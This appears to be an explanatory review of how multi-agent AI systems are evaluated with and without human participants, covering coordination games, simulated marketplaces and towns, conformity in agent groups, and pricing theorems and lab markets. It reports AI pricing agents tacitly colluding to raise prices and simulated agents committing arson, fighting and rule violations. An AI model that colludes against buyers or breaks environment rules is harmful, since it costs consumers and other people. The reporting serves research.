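# Evaluating multi-agent AI systems with and without human participants

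## What AI-only and mixed evaluations are

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. Many agents today consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to a memory and tools such as a search engine or a payment service. Companies and private users let these agents set prices, buy goods, answer customers and trade. As the number of agents grows, they deal with each other more often. Several agents that act in one environment and affect each other's results form a multi-agent system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, add that the agents in such a system adapt to one another, which can produce feedback loops and unpredictability.

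Researchers evaluate a multi-agent system by running it and measuring outcomes such as prices, the number of collisions, or who ends up with the money. In an AI-only evaluation, every participant that makes decisions is an AI system. In a mixed evaluation, real people and AI agents act in the same environment and affect each other's results. Most places where agents work also contain people who set their own prices, pick their own routes or haggle for themselves, so results from an AI-only evaluation may not hold there.

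Evaluators use both kinds of test to look for emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole group that cannot be found by testing one member alone. A traffic jam is the usual example, since inspecting a single car will not reveal it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes conventions and norms that become established across a whole population of language-model agents, even though the agents interact only locally.

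### Two cars on a narrow road

A toy example illustrates most of the argument for mixed evaluation. Two cars approach each other on a narrow road without markings, and each driver keeps either left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass and each scores 1; otherwise they crash and each scores 0.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
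| **Driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. Formally, Uᵢ(Sᵢ*, S₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(Sᵢ, S₋ᵢ*) for every participant i and every alternative strategy Sᵢ, where Uᵢ is participant i's average payoff, Sᵢ* is participant i's equilibrium strategy, and S₋ᵢ* is everyone else's equilibrium strategies. When two drivers approach each other, both keeping left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches alone will crash. Both keeping right is also an equilibrium, and the definition does not determine which of the two a given pair of drivers will reach.

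Suppose a developer trains two driving agents by self-play, against copies of themselves or similar agents. At first they crash about half the time. By luck, keeping left works slightly better in the early rounds, and soon both agents always keep left. The developer runs ten thousand test drives without a crash. Then one of the cars meets a human driver who keeps right. The test drives accurately measured how the agents behave with each other, but they were useless for predicting this encounter. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination, where the parties share a goal but still fail to cooperate.

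The example extends to a population in which agents that keep left drive a share p of the cars, people who keep right drive the rest, and cars meet at random. An agent meets a person, and they crash, in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of all encounters. There are no crashes when all the drivers are people or all are agents, but 18% of encounters end in a crash when 10% of the drivers are agents, and 50% do when half are. A tester who measured only the all-human and all-AI roads, and assumed that the result for a half-and-half road must lie between them, would predict no crashes.

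So a group's outcome depends on how many people and how many AI agents are in it. A result from an all-AI group may not hold when half the members are people, and a mixed group's result may fall outside the range between the all-human and all-AI results. The road example is contrived, because real drivers look up and swerve. It shows that the problem is possible, but how often it occurs in markets or traffic is an empirical question.

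### Who takes part

The participants in an experiment can be AI agents only, people only, both, or AI agents and models of people. An all-human group provides the baseline for conditions before AI agents were introduced. A group with both reproduces partial adoption, in which some participants delegate their decisions to an AI agent and others decide for themselves. Models of people cost less than human participants and can be human proxies (programs fitted to human data) or simulated users (language models prompted to play a person). Their usefulness depends on how closely they match the people they replace.

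A test is mixed only if the people involved can affect the agents. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026), which codes existing evaluations by whether and how people take part, lists one from 2023 that does not qualify. Thirty crowd workers and four in-house annotators graded transcripts of an agent's conversation with GPT-3.5, but none of them talked to the agent, so they could not affect it. Some researchers use "mixed" differently, for groups of AI agents that run on different companies' models, with no people involved.

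### Why so many tests leave people out

Several entries in that table are marked "no human participants." One describes an evaluation that measures win rates in the video game StarCraft and leaves collaboration between people and AI to future work.

Money and time are much of the reason evaluations leave people out. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a route-choice experiment that required ethics approval, informed consent, payments and 240 people, who were placed with 240 AI agents in 24 rooms of twenty. Over four days, the people ran out of time on 93 of 9,360 decisions, and six of them dropped out permanently. The researchers also filled the rooms that needed more people first, so the mix of people and agents in a room was related to when its participants arrived, which weakens any causal conclusion. Tests with only AI agents avoid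 these problems. Tests that use people only as judges are also expensive. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) objects to imitation games, in which judges decide how human an agent seems, partly because every new agent requires fresh judges.

Researchers can also wipe an AI agent's memory, change one setting and run the same day again, whereas a person would remember what they learned the first time. Because no human participants can be harmed, testers can let agents rob each other, or show them false reports of food poisoning at a competitor, without first asking an ethics board for permission to test this on the public.

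For some purposes, an AI-only test is the right one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in the configuration in which they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds, because individually safe agents can still form an unsafe system. By the same reasoning, the test should include people if the deployment does and leave them out if it doesn't, as with an automated warehouse or a set of programs that exchange data too fast for a person to follow.

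### Three AI-only tests

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI assistants shop for customers and other AI agents respond for businesses. The larger version has 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant can search, send messages, receive offers and pay. A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement. For a successful purchase, the customer's gain is the value of the order, set at twice its average price, minus the price paid.

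When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, the better models came very close to the highest total gain possible in the market. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model, assistants took the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases and almost never took the third, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a good offer.

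That last figure describes a market in which every seller replies at machine speed. A restaurant owner typing offers by hand would presumably reply last nearly every time, and human customers might well compare offers before paying. These runs don't show how the market would behave with such people in it. Bansal and colleagues name markets with both human and AI participants as an extension, and note that the same steps of searching, negotiating and paying would work for either.

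*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) left agents to themselves for fifteen days, whereas the marketplace tests single purchases. It used five copies of a small simulated town, each with ten agents and the same roles, voting procedure and rules against theft, violence and arson. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth on a mixture of all four. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived, and none committed a crime. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, but arson and fighting were constant in their town. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents all died within four days, the GPT-5-mini agents also died, and the mixed town ended with three survivors.

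The "mixed" town had no people in it, but it gives direct evidence of how the mix of models affects agents' behavior. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The mixed town's results did not always fall between those of the single-model towns. Its agents passed credits to each other at a rate of 4.44 per agent per day, compared with 0.81 in the Claude town and 1.40 in the Gemini town, the only other towns with a surviving economy.

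These numbers are tentative because they come from one representative run per town, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok rate comes from a society that lasted four days. The sources also disagree on the total for the mixed town. The paper reports 237 violations, while Emergence AI's *Emergence World* announcement reports 352 crimes. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. The results are a good illustration of the same model behaving differently under the same rules when the agents around it were different.

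*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes a more controlled study that varied only the number of agents. Language models played the naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. An agent remembers only its last five encounters and receives no information about the wider group. This allows just 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers could record a model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then simulate huge populations without querying the model again. Quadir, who reported the study for City St George's, University of London, gives the range as two agents to a million.

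Groups nearly always settled on one word, often a different one from the word their members favoured at the start. Interaction could strengthen an initial leaning, create one among neutral agents, or reverse it. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay", while smaller groups showed no such reversal. In a small group, early chance decides the outcome, because a word that gets ahead soon fills most of the agents' memories. In a larger group, chance averages out, and the outcome depends on how the model tends to react to what it remembers. Above a certain size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. That size was two agents for some combinations of model and word pair, and around ten thousand for others. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly reports that,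 with newer models and groups of 20 to 500 agents, larger groups were at least as prone as smaller ones to drift into a shared opinion at odds with their members' own alignment.

A group's size is part of its composition, so composition matters even in groups with no people. But Flint and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same underlying model. Their study can therefore show that a test at one group size may be misleading about another, but not how including a few people would affect the thresholds.

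### What changes when people join

Adding people to a group of AI agents has three effects that are easy to confuse. The people act differently from the agents they replace, the remaining agents respond to the people, and the people adapt to the agents.

On the narrow road, the person who keeps right is acting differently from the driverless cars, which keep left. An agent that keeps learning after its release may move to the right after a few collisions, which is a response. The person may notice that the cars keep left and move to the left, which is an adaptation. If both adjust at the same time, they swap sides and crash again, so evaluators can't safely study each effect alone and add up the results.

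The way people adapt is the hardest effect to reproduce with software. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review experiments in which people cooperate less with a partner once they know it is a machine. In one of them, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots were better than people at eliciting cooperation in a repeated game, but lost this advantage when the experimenters disclosed that they were bots. People were reacting to the disclosure, since the bots' skill had not changed. In another, by Shirado and colleagues, pairs of people steered remote vehicles past each other. Automatic steering assistance made them less willing to take turns giving way, even after the experimenters switched it off.

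A human proxy fitted to recordings of people interacting with each other may capture how they act, and it lets the AI agents respond to that behavior. It will not learn to distrust a bot unless the recordings include people who had encountered one. Tests without people can miss benefits as well as dangers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points to creative breakthroughs when people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with an AI partner, which a test of the AI alone would never reveal.

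In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) explicitly claim that tests with AI agents alone "can fail to capture emergent behaviors in real-world ecosystems", because sellers in real markets rarely all adopt pricing software. Some distrust it, and others avoid it under pressure from regulators. Earlier the same year, Hammond and colleagues had criticised developers for testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and had asked for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. They were mainly concerned with the step from one agent to many, while Collina and colleagues were concerned with the further step of adding people to a group of agents.

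They drew this conclusion from a mathematical model of price-setting, in which one person setting prices by hand can undo high prices that the AI agents would otherwise sustain. They did not compare actual evaluations with and without people, and their wording ("suggests", "can fail") is suitably modest. Yasseri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the experimental literature. They see AI-only studies as a source of mechanisms and hypotheses, and think only direct investigation can establish how those mechanisms work in a population that includes people.

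## Theory: what happens when some people do not use an AI agent

Collina and colleagues reached their result about hand-set prices by analysing a market in which N sellers offer the same good, which costs nothing to produce, over T rounds. In each round, every seller picks a price between 0 and 1 without seeing the others' choices. The seller with the lowest price makes the only sale and earns that price. Sellers who tie for the lowest price share the sale. Prices move in steps of 1/K, so with K = 100 a seller can charge 0.99 or 1 but nothing in between. The market price is the lowest price in each round, averaged over all rounds.

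If the sellers met only once, the price would fall to almost zero, since anyone charging more would lose the sale to a rival who charged slightly less. Over many rounds, sellers can deter undercutting by threatening to cut their own prices in response. Suppose all ten sellers in a market charge 1, and each will charge 0 forever if anyone ever charges less. Each earns 0.1 a round on average as long as they all keep charging 1. A seller who undercuts the rest earns 0.99 once and then nothing, which is less over a long run. This is tacit collusion, in which the price stays at the monopoly level although the sellers have made no agreement.

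The model assumes that the AI agents have settled on strategies of this kind, which form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Approximate means that an agent might still gain about 1/T per round by switching strategies alone. If the equilibrium had to be exact, a known last round would prevent collusion. No agent can be punished after the last round, so every agent would undercut in it. That would remove the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. With the approximation, there are equilibria at every market price from 0 to 1.

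Then one seller stops using its agent and sets prices by hand. The other agents keep the strategies they had, including the threats.

### A person as a no-regret learner

To work out what happens next, the model needs a rule for how the person behaves. Collina and colleagues use a no-regret strategy, an assumption they take from earlier research on auctions. A seller's regret is the amount it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, against the prices its rivals actually charged, minus the amount it did earn:

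regret = max over p of Σₜ u(p, rivals' prices in round t) − Σₜ u(price charged in round t, rivals' prices in round t)

Here u is the seller's earnings in one round. Five rounds are enough to show the calculation, with prices in steps of 0.1:

| Round | Rivals' lowest price | Price set by hand | Earned | Earnings at a constant 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
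| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | | | **1.6** | **2.7** |

No other constant price does better than 0.9, so the seller's regret is 1.1, or 0.22 per round. A strategy is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the rivals do. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a rock-paper-scissors player who notices too late that the opponent chose rock more than half the time and that playing paper every round would have won more often. Fairly simple strategies avoid this regret, such as mostly choosing the option that would have worked best so far and occasionally trying another.

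The regret calculation takes the rivals' prices as given, although in a real market charging 0.9 in the first round might have started a price war. A no-regret seller whose rivals all charge 1 will therefore learn to charge just under 1, even if that triggers retaliation the rivals have threatened. The person in this model learns from experience which prices lead to sales and never thinks about retaliation.

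### One seller prices by hand

In the market where agents threaten to charge 0, the person soon undercuts and the price collapses. The person's undercutting lowers the price only from 1 to 0.99, and the agents' retaliation causes the rest of the fall.

Agents could use a milder threat and drop their price to 1/N instead of 0. Undercutting would still be unprofitable, because nobody could earn more than 1/N a round afterwards. The person ends up charging slightly less than 1/N and making every sale, so with ten sellers the market price is about 0.1. That is a tenth of the earlier price but well above zero. It remains to be shown how high a price the agents could preserve with the best possible threat.

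How often the rivals can all charge high prices depends on how much the hand-pricing seller earns. Let c be that seller's average earnings per round, and let s be the share of rounds in which the rivals' lowest price is above some price p. A seller charging p throughout would have made the sale in all of those rounds and earned at least p × s per round on average. A no-regret seller does at least as well as any constant price, apart from an error that fades over time, so p × s can't exceed c, and s is at most c/p.

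For a price that lies between 0 and 1, adding up these shares over all values of p gives the average price. No share can exceed 1, so the average of the rivals' lowest price is at most

∫₀¹ min(1, c/p) dp = c + c ln(1/c) = c(1 + ln(1/c)).

The market price can't be higher than this, since it also counts the rounds in which the person is cheapest.

The price ceiling depends on the number of sellers, N, through c. Together the sellers earn at most 1 per round, so the lowest earner gets at most 1/N while using its agent. In an equilibrium, no seller can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this seller would still earn no more than about 1/N if it priced by hand. Substituting c = 1/N into the formula gives a ceiling of (1 + ln N)/N on the market price.

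Collina and colleagues prove their theorem for any seller who earns no more than the median, and state the ceiling only up to a constant factor. Such a seller can earn up to nearly 2/N, because at least half the sellers earn as much or more. With c = 2/N and ten sellers, the ceiling is 0.52, compared with 0.33 for the lowest earner.

There may be no useful ceiling for a top earner. In one example with three or more sellers, one always charges 0.99 while the others charge 1 and sell nothing. The others threaten to charge 0 if one of them undercuts, but they ignore the favoured seller's lower price. No seller can gain more than a single sale by changing strategy, so this counts as an equilibrium. If the favoured seller starts pricing by hand, it learns to charge 0.99, and nothing changes for buyers. Its earnings c are close to 1, and at c = 1 the formula gives a ceiling of 1. Collina and colleagues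 call the example pathological, but they use it to suggest that regulators may achieve more by enforcing no-regret pricing among low earners than by watching only the most profitable firms.

### The best threat available to the agents

Collina and colleagues show that the ceiling of (1 + ln N)/N is tight by constructing agents that reach it. With ten sellers, each agent watches one other seller. If that seller undercuts, the agent watching it starts drawing its price at random from an equal-revenue distribution, where the chance of a price of at least p is 0.1/p. The remaining eight sellers keep their price at 1. The agent drawing at random charges 1 in a tenth of the rounds, at least 0.5 in a fifth of them, at least 0.2 in half, and never less than 0.1.

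The person earns about 0.1 a round against these draws at any price between 0.1 and 1, so the original undercutting brought no gain. The designers adjust the probabilities very slightly to make 0.99 the best choice. The person learns to charge 0.99 and sells only when the agent charges 1, which happens in a tenth of rounds. The agent sells in the other rounds at lower prices. The market price averages 0.33, of which the person earns 0.10 and the agent 0.23. Only one agent responds because the lowest of nine separate draws would usually be close to 0.1.

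| Number of sellers | Price before anyone prices by hand | Price after, if agents threaten 1/N | Price after, with the best threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.056 |

A single person therefore has a large effect in a market with a hundred sellers, but in a market with two sellers, the agents could hold the price at 85% of the monopoly level.

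### Several sellers price by hand

When M sellers set prices by hand, the same formula gives a ceiling on the market price D that doesn't depend on how the AI agents behave. The M sellers together earn at most D per round, so at least one of them earns at most D/M. Substituting c = D/M into the formula gives D ≤ (D/M)(1 + ln(M/D)), which rearranges to D ≤ M/e^(M−1).

| Sellers who price by hand | Ceiling on the market price |
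|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

The agents don't have to be in equilibrium, and the people can be high or low earners. For a single hand-pricing seller, this argument gives only the trivial ceiling of 1, so the earlier result needed its extra assumptions. The figure for three people (0.41) is higher than the figure for one low earner among ten (0.33) because an equilibrium limits what one seller can gain by switching alone, but not what several can gain by switching together.

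Adding a second person can raise the price. Collina and colleagues describe agents that charge 0 forever after exactly one seller undercuts them, but keep charging 1 if several undercut in the same round. The price falls to 0 with one person in that market, but can stay as high as 0.74 with two. An evaluator who tested the agents with only one human participant could therefore greatly underestimate the price in a market with two.

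*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) derives the formula for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If n no-regret bidders all value the item at v, the auctioneer receives at least (1 − n/e^(n−1))v. For two bidders, that is 26% of the item's value. Low bids in an auction correspond to high prices in a market, so buyers facing two no-regret sellers pay at most 74% of the monopoly price. In the worst case for two bidders, both always bid the same randomly varying amount. Two people who set prices independently would struggle to match each other so exactly, so their buyers would probably pay less than this maximum.

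### Agents that know who prices by hand

So far, the agents have been carrying out threats they designed for each other against a person who doesn't understand those threats. Collina and colleagues also consider agents that know which seller prices by hand and how that seller learns, and that can choose new strategies accordingly. This reverses the result for a single person.

The agents can all charge 1, ignore what the person does, and threaten only each other. The person learns to charge 0.99 and makes every sale, so the market price stays near 1 however many sellers there are. The earlier ceiling fails because the person's earnings can now exceed 1/N.

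In this version the agents earn nothing, and their owners would presumably not tolerate that for long. But with at least four sellers there is another equilibrium, in which one agent competes with the person by setting random prices similar to those described above, while the other agents keep their price at 1. The agents as a group then keep a share of the revenue that doesn't shrink as the market grows.

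The theorem shows that aware agents could keep prices high, but not that they would find such an equilibrium in practice. Awareness also does not help them against several people, because the ceiling of M/e^(M−1) holds however the agents behave. Five no-regret sellers would still bring the price down to 0.09 or less.

Whether agents can adapt like this depends on the technology. A program trained by trial and error usually has a fixed policy once a company deploys it. A language model receives the history of prices in its input, and Collina and colleagues think more capable models might detect hand pricing and respond to it. If they do, a mixed evaluation of current agents could give false reassurance about later ones.

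### How much depends on the assumptions

The derivation assumes that goods are identical and all buyers go to the cheapest seller. If some customers prefer a particular brand or a nearby shop, a slightly lower price wins only part of the market. It then no longer follows that a seller would have made the sale by charging p when its rivals charged more than p. Nobody has shown that the (1 + ln N)/N ceiling holds in such a market.

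There is some evidence that high prices can survive in a market with two sellers, even when one is a no-regret learner and the other makes no threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) paired a no-regret learner with a seller who draws prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything. The unresponsive seller charges high prices most of the time and occasionally undercuts, so the learner learns to charge high prices too. Both sellers earn a substantial fraction of the monopoly revenue, and neither would gain much by changing strategy. The result holds both when the cheapest seller gets every customer and when demand is smoother, so that more expensive sellers keep some customers.

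Software can often change a price many times before a person changes it once. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm with a fast algorithm and a rival without one, selling similar but not identical goods. The rival cares only about its profit in the current period, so ordinary collusion is impossible. The algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival picks any other price, the algorithm instantly switches to its own most profitable response. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, but that earns it no more than charging 2.15, so it charges 2.15.

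Without the algorithm both firms would charge 1.00, so the two prices are 93% and 115% above the competitive level. The firm with the algorithm earns 1.21, up from 0.75 and more than the 1.00 it would earn in a perfect cartel. Its rival earns 0.76, barely more than before. These figures are for the extreme case in which the algorithm reacts instantly and the firm never reprograms it, but smaller speed advantages also raise prices. In an extension, the algorithm can still push the rival's price above the competitive level when the rival sees only its own prices and profits and learns by trial and error. In this theory, when the rival is a person pricing by hand, the software can raise the price by itself, without collusion. Which of the two theories fits a given market may depend largely on how quickly each seller can respond.

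In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained pricing programs in pairs, then matched them with unfamiliar opponents for up to 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They assumed an equilibrium in which each owner chose the program and learning speed that did best against the others' choices. When both sellers had a cost of 1, programs using Q-learning, a common learning method, earned 50 to 70% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. When one seller's cost was 0.8, collusion did not persist because the lower-cost seller gained too much by undercutting.

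Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats between the trained programs, meaning threats that it would be in a seller's interest to carry out. The pricing theorems don't require credible threats, since an agent that has committed to charging 0 forever will do so even at its own expense. But if real agents keep prices high in some other way, it's less clear that one person undercutting them would make prices collapse as they do in the model.

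Language models depart from the theory in another way. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices against each other, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices ended up 22% above the competitive level with two copies, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The theorems give a single person the most influence in large markets, but in these experiments groups of five agents barely colluded even without a person.

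A seller that doesn't follow the others' pattern can disrupt collusion whether or not it is human. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one of two language models with a Q-learning program, prices were only 2 to 8% above the competitive level.

**People as no-regret learners.** The theory itself gives reasons to doubt this assumption, though the real test is data on what people do, which a later section covers. A shopkeeper who understands the agents' threat could charge 1 and share in the high profits, and the price would then never fall. Other people will keep repeating the same mistake for years. Aaron Roth, one of the computer scientists who worked on the two-seller model, told Quanta Magazine, "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb."

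The strong results also apply only in the long run, which someone who sets prices weekly may not reach. A standard learning rule guarantees total regret of at most √(T ln n / 2) over T rounds with n possible prices. Someone who chooses among 101 prices once a week has only 52 rounds in a year, so the guarantee allows regret of about 0.21 per round. Adding this to c = 0.1 raises the ceiling for the lowest earner among ten sellers from 0.33 to 0.67, although the person might learn faster than the guarantee requires.

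Experiments in laboratory markets, covered in the next section, give mixed support. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) found that prices in two-firm markets stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. In contrast, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that prices were higher when two people had no algorithm available than when they could delegate to a collusive one.

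### Sharing cheap electricity

When pricing agents cooperate, buyers pay higher prices, so a seller who stays outside the arrangement helps buyers. In other settings, cooperation among agents benefits everyone, and people who don't use an agent can undermine it or take advantage of it. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies an example in which households decide when to run their appliances.

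Two households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour while total demand is at most 5 kilowatts, and $10 when both appliances are on. If both start at their preferred time, each pays $500, for a total of $1,000. If one waits ten hours, each pays $250 for electricity, but the household that waits also suffers inconvenience worth $30 an hour, or $300. Including the inconvenience, the total falls to $800.

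Not waiting costs $500, waiting one hour costs $505, and waiting the full ten hours costs $550. So, left to themselves, both households run their appliances at the expensive time.

Perera and colleagues reduce this to a table of costs, so lower numbers are better. The first number in each cell is household A's cost:

| | B keeps preferred time | B moves away |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps preferred time** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + p |
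| **A moves away** | 1 + p, 0 | 2 + p, 2 + p |

Here p is the net loss from moving while the other household stays put, and it lies between 0 and 1. If p were negative, people would move without encouragement, and if it were above 1, the total cost would be lowest when nobody moved. If we treat $250 as zero and count in units of $250, p is 0.2 for the two households above.

The households face the same choice every day, so they could take turns. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a household gives to tomorrow's costs relative to today's. The household that moves first pays 1 + p today, nothing tomorrow, 1 + p the day after, and so on. This adds up to (1 + p)/(1 − δ²). If nobody ever moves, each household pays 1 every day, or 1/(1 − δ) in total. Taking turns is cheaper for the first mover when

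(1 + p)/(1 − δ²) < 1/(1 − δ), which simplifies to p < δ.

So the cost of moving has to be smaller than the weight households place on tomorrow. The household that moves second always does better than the first, because its inconvenience comes a day later. In the dollar example, taking turns lowers each household's average daily cost from $500 to $400.

Turn-taking is an equilibrium when p < δ, but so is everyone always keeping their preferred time. To see which one learners would reach, Perera and colleagues simulated two populations in which strategies that did better than average became more common. They ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points with p = 0.5. At δ = 0.51, most ended with everyone keeping their preferred time. At δ = 0.95, more simulations reached turn-taking, but few households are that patient.

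The proposed remedy is to give the delegated agents an extra reward during training. An agent receives it for giving up its cheapest schedule in a way that lowers prices for others, provided that its own cost and everyone else's are below their recent averages. The reward is Ω × C/R, where C is the extra cost the agent accepted, R is its total cost, and Ω is a large constant. The reward is only a training signal, so no money changes hands, and the agent can calculate it from total demand and prices without information about its neighbours' habits. With this reward, the simulated populations learned to take turns even at δ = 0.51, and average costs fell by about 25%.

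### Early adopters and free riders

Perera and colleagues then gave the extra reward to only one of the two populations. Both populations had lower costs than when neither received it. They conclude that a household can adopt such an agent without being worse off, whatever the others do. But when δ was low, households without the agent gained more, because the rewarded agents were more likely to make the first move.

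The cost formulas show how lopsided this can be. The table gives the average daily cost, with later days weighted by δ, when p = 0.5 and the adopter moves first:

| | Household with the agent | Household without it |
|---|---|---|
| No turn-taking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn-taking, δ = 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Turn-taking, δ = 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

At δ = 0.51, the early adopter saves less than 1% while the neighbour saves almost half. The adopter isn't worse off, but households have little incentive to buy the device, since each would rather the neighbour bought it. The adopter is also only protected from a loss if p is smaller than δ. Otherwise the first mover's cost rises above 1, and an agent that still took turns because of its extra reward would lose its owner money.

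Early adopters fare differently in the pricing models. In Brown and MacKay's market, the only firm with an algorithm gets nearly all of the gain, and its rival does about as well as before. In Collina and colleagues' market, the first seller to adopt an agent has little to gain from collusion. If nine of ten sellers still price by hand, the market price can't exceed 0.003, and this ceiling stays below 0.1 until fewer than five sellers price by hand.

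The "humans" in the energy study are also modelled learners. Households without an agent follow the same learning equations as households with one, and differ only in lacking the extra reward. No person took part, and the test of partial adoption used only the two-household cost table. A real household might ignore the price of electricity and run its appliance at the same hour every day. If its neighbour did this, an agent that moved away from its preferred time would lose p on the first day, gain nothing in return, and move back.

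## Laboratory markets with people and pricing algorithms

The pricing theorems model people as learning rules, but the experiments below use human volunteers, mostly from university subject pools in Germany, who are paid more if their firm earns more. Several of these experiments use the same simple price game, so their results are easy to compare.

### The game

Two or three firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. A computer simulates 60 buyers, each of whom wants one unit per round and will pay up to 4 for it. Each firm picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5 without seeing the others' choices. All the buyers go to the cheapest firm, and firms that tie for the lowest price share them equally. Everyone then sees all the prices. After each round there is a 95% chance of another, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average and no firm can plan around a known last round.

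| Profit per round | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges 4 | 120 each | 80 each |
| One firm charges 3, the rest charge 4 | 180 for the undercutter, 0 for its rival | 180 for the undercutter, 0 for its rivals |
| Everyone charges 1 | 30 each | 20 each |

The monopoly price is 4. The usual competitive benchmark is 1, because when every firm charges 1, a firm that raises its price sells nothing and a firm that cuts its price to 0 earns nothing. Undercutting the monopoly price is more tempting with three firms than with two, because it raises a firm's profit for one round from 80 to 180 with three firms and from 120 to 180 with two.

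### How an algorithm learns to keep the price at 4

Werner trained pricing programs for this game with Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row stands for one combination of prices that the firms may have charged in the previous round, and each column for a price the program could charge now, so a two-firm market needs 36 rows and 6 columns. Every entry is an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program corrects the entry it has just used:

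new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × highest estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate α, around 0.03 in the programs Werner eventually used, controls how far a single round can move an estimate. Most of the time the program charges the price with the highest estimate. In round t it instead picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where β is tiny, so it experiments a lot at first and eventually stops.

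The program contains no instruction to collude. Werner ran two or three copies of it against each other, each with its own table, until the best price in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Werner repeated this 10 million times for each market size, varying α and β. With the values chosen for the experiment, the market price averaged 3.97 with two programs and 2.26 with three.

For the mixed markets, Werner then picked the trained program that scored best on profit and on how well it had learned to respond to its rivals. The selected programs for two and three firms follow almost the same rule, which game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift. The program charges 4 if all firms charged 4 or all firms charged 1 in the previous round. Otherwise it charges 1.

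If a rival undercuts to 3, the algorithm charges 1 in the next round. If the rival also charges 1 in that round, the algorithm returns to 4 in the following one. With two firms, this single round of low prices makes undercutting less profitable than staying at 4. The undercutter earns 180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5 over the two rounds, compared with 120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234 for staying at 4. With three firms, undercutting is still more profitable, earning 180 + 0.95 × 20 = 199 compared with 80 + 0.95 × 80 = 156.

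In two-firm markets, the rule emerged repeatedly across training runs, and all of the 100 best-scoring programs that Werner examined had learned exactly this rule. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a proof that Q-learning in self-play can learn win-stay, lose-shift in a simpler two-player game, provided that both players share one table and start with optimistic estimates. In three-firm markets, only 26 of the best 100 programs learned the same rule, and across all the values of α and β that Werner tried, just over half of the programs learned to charge 1.

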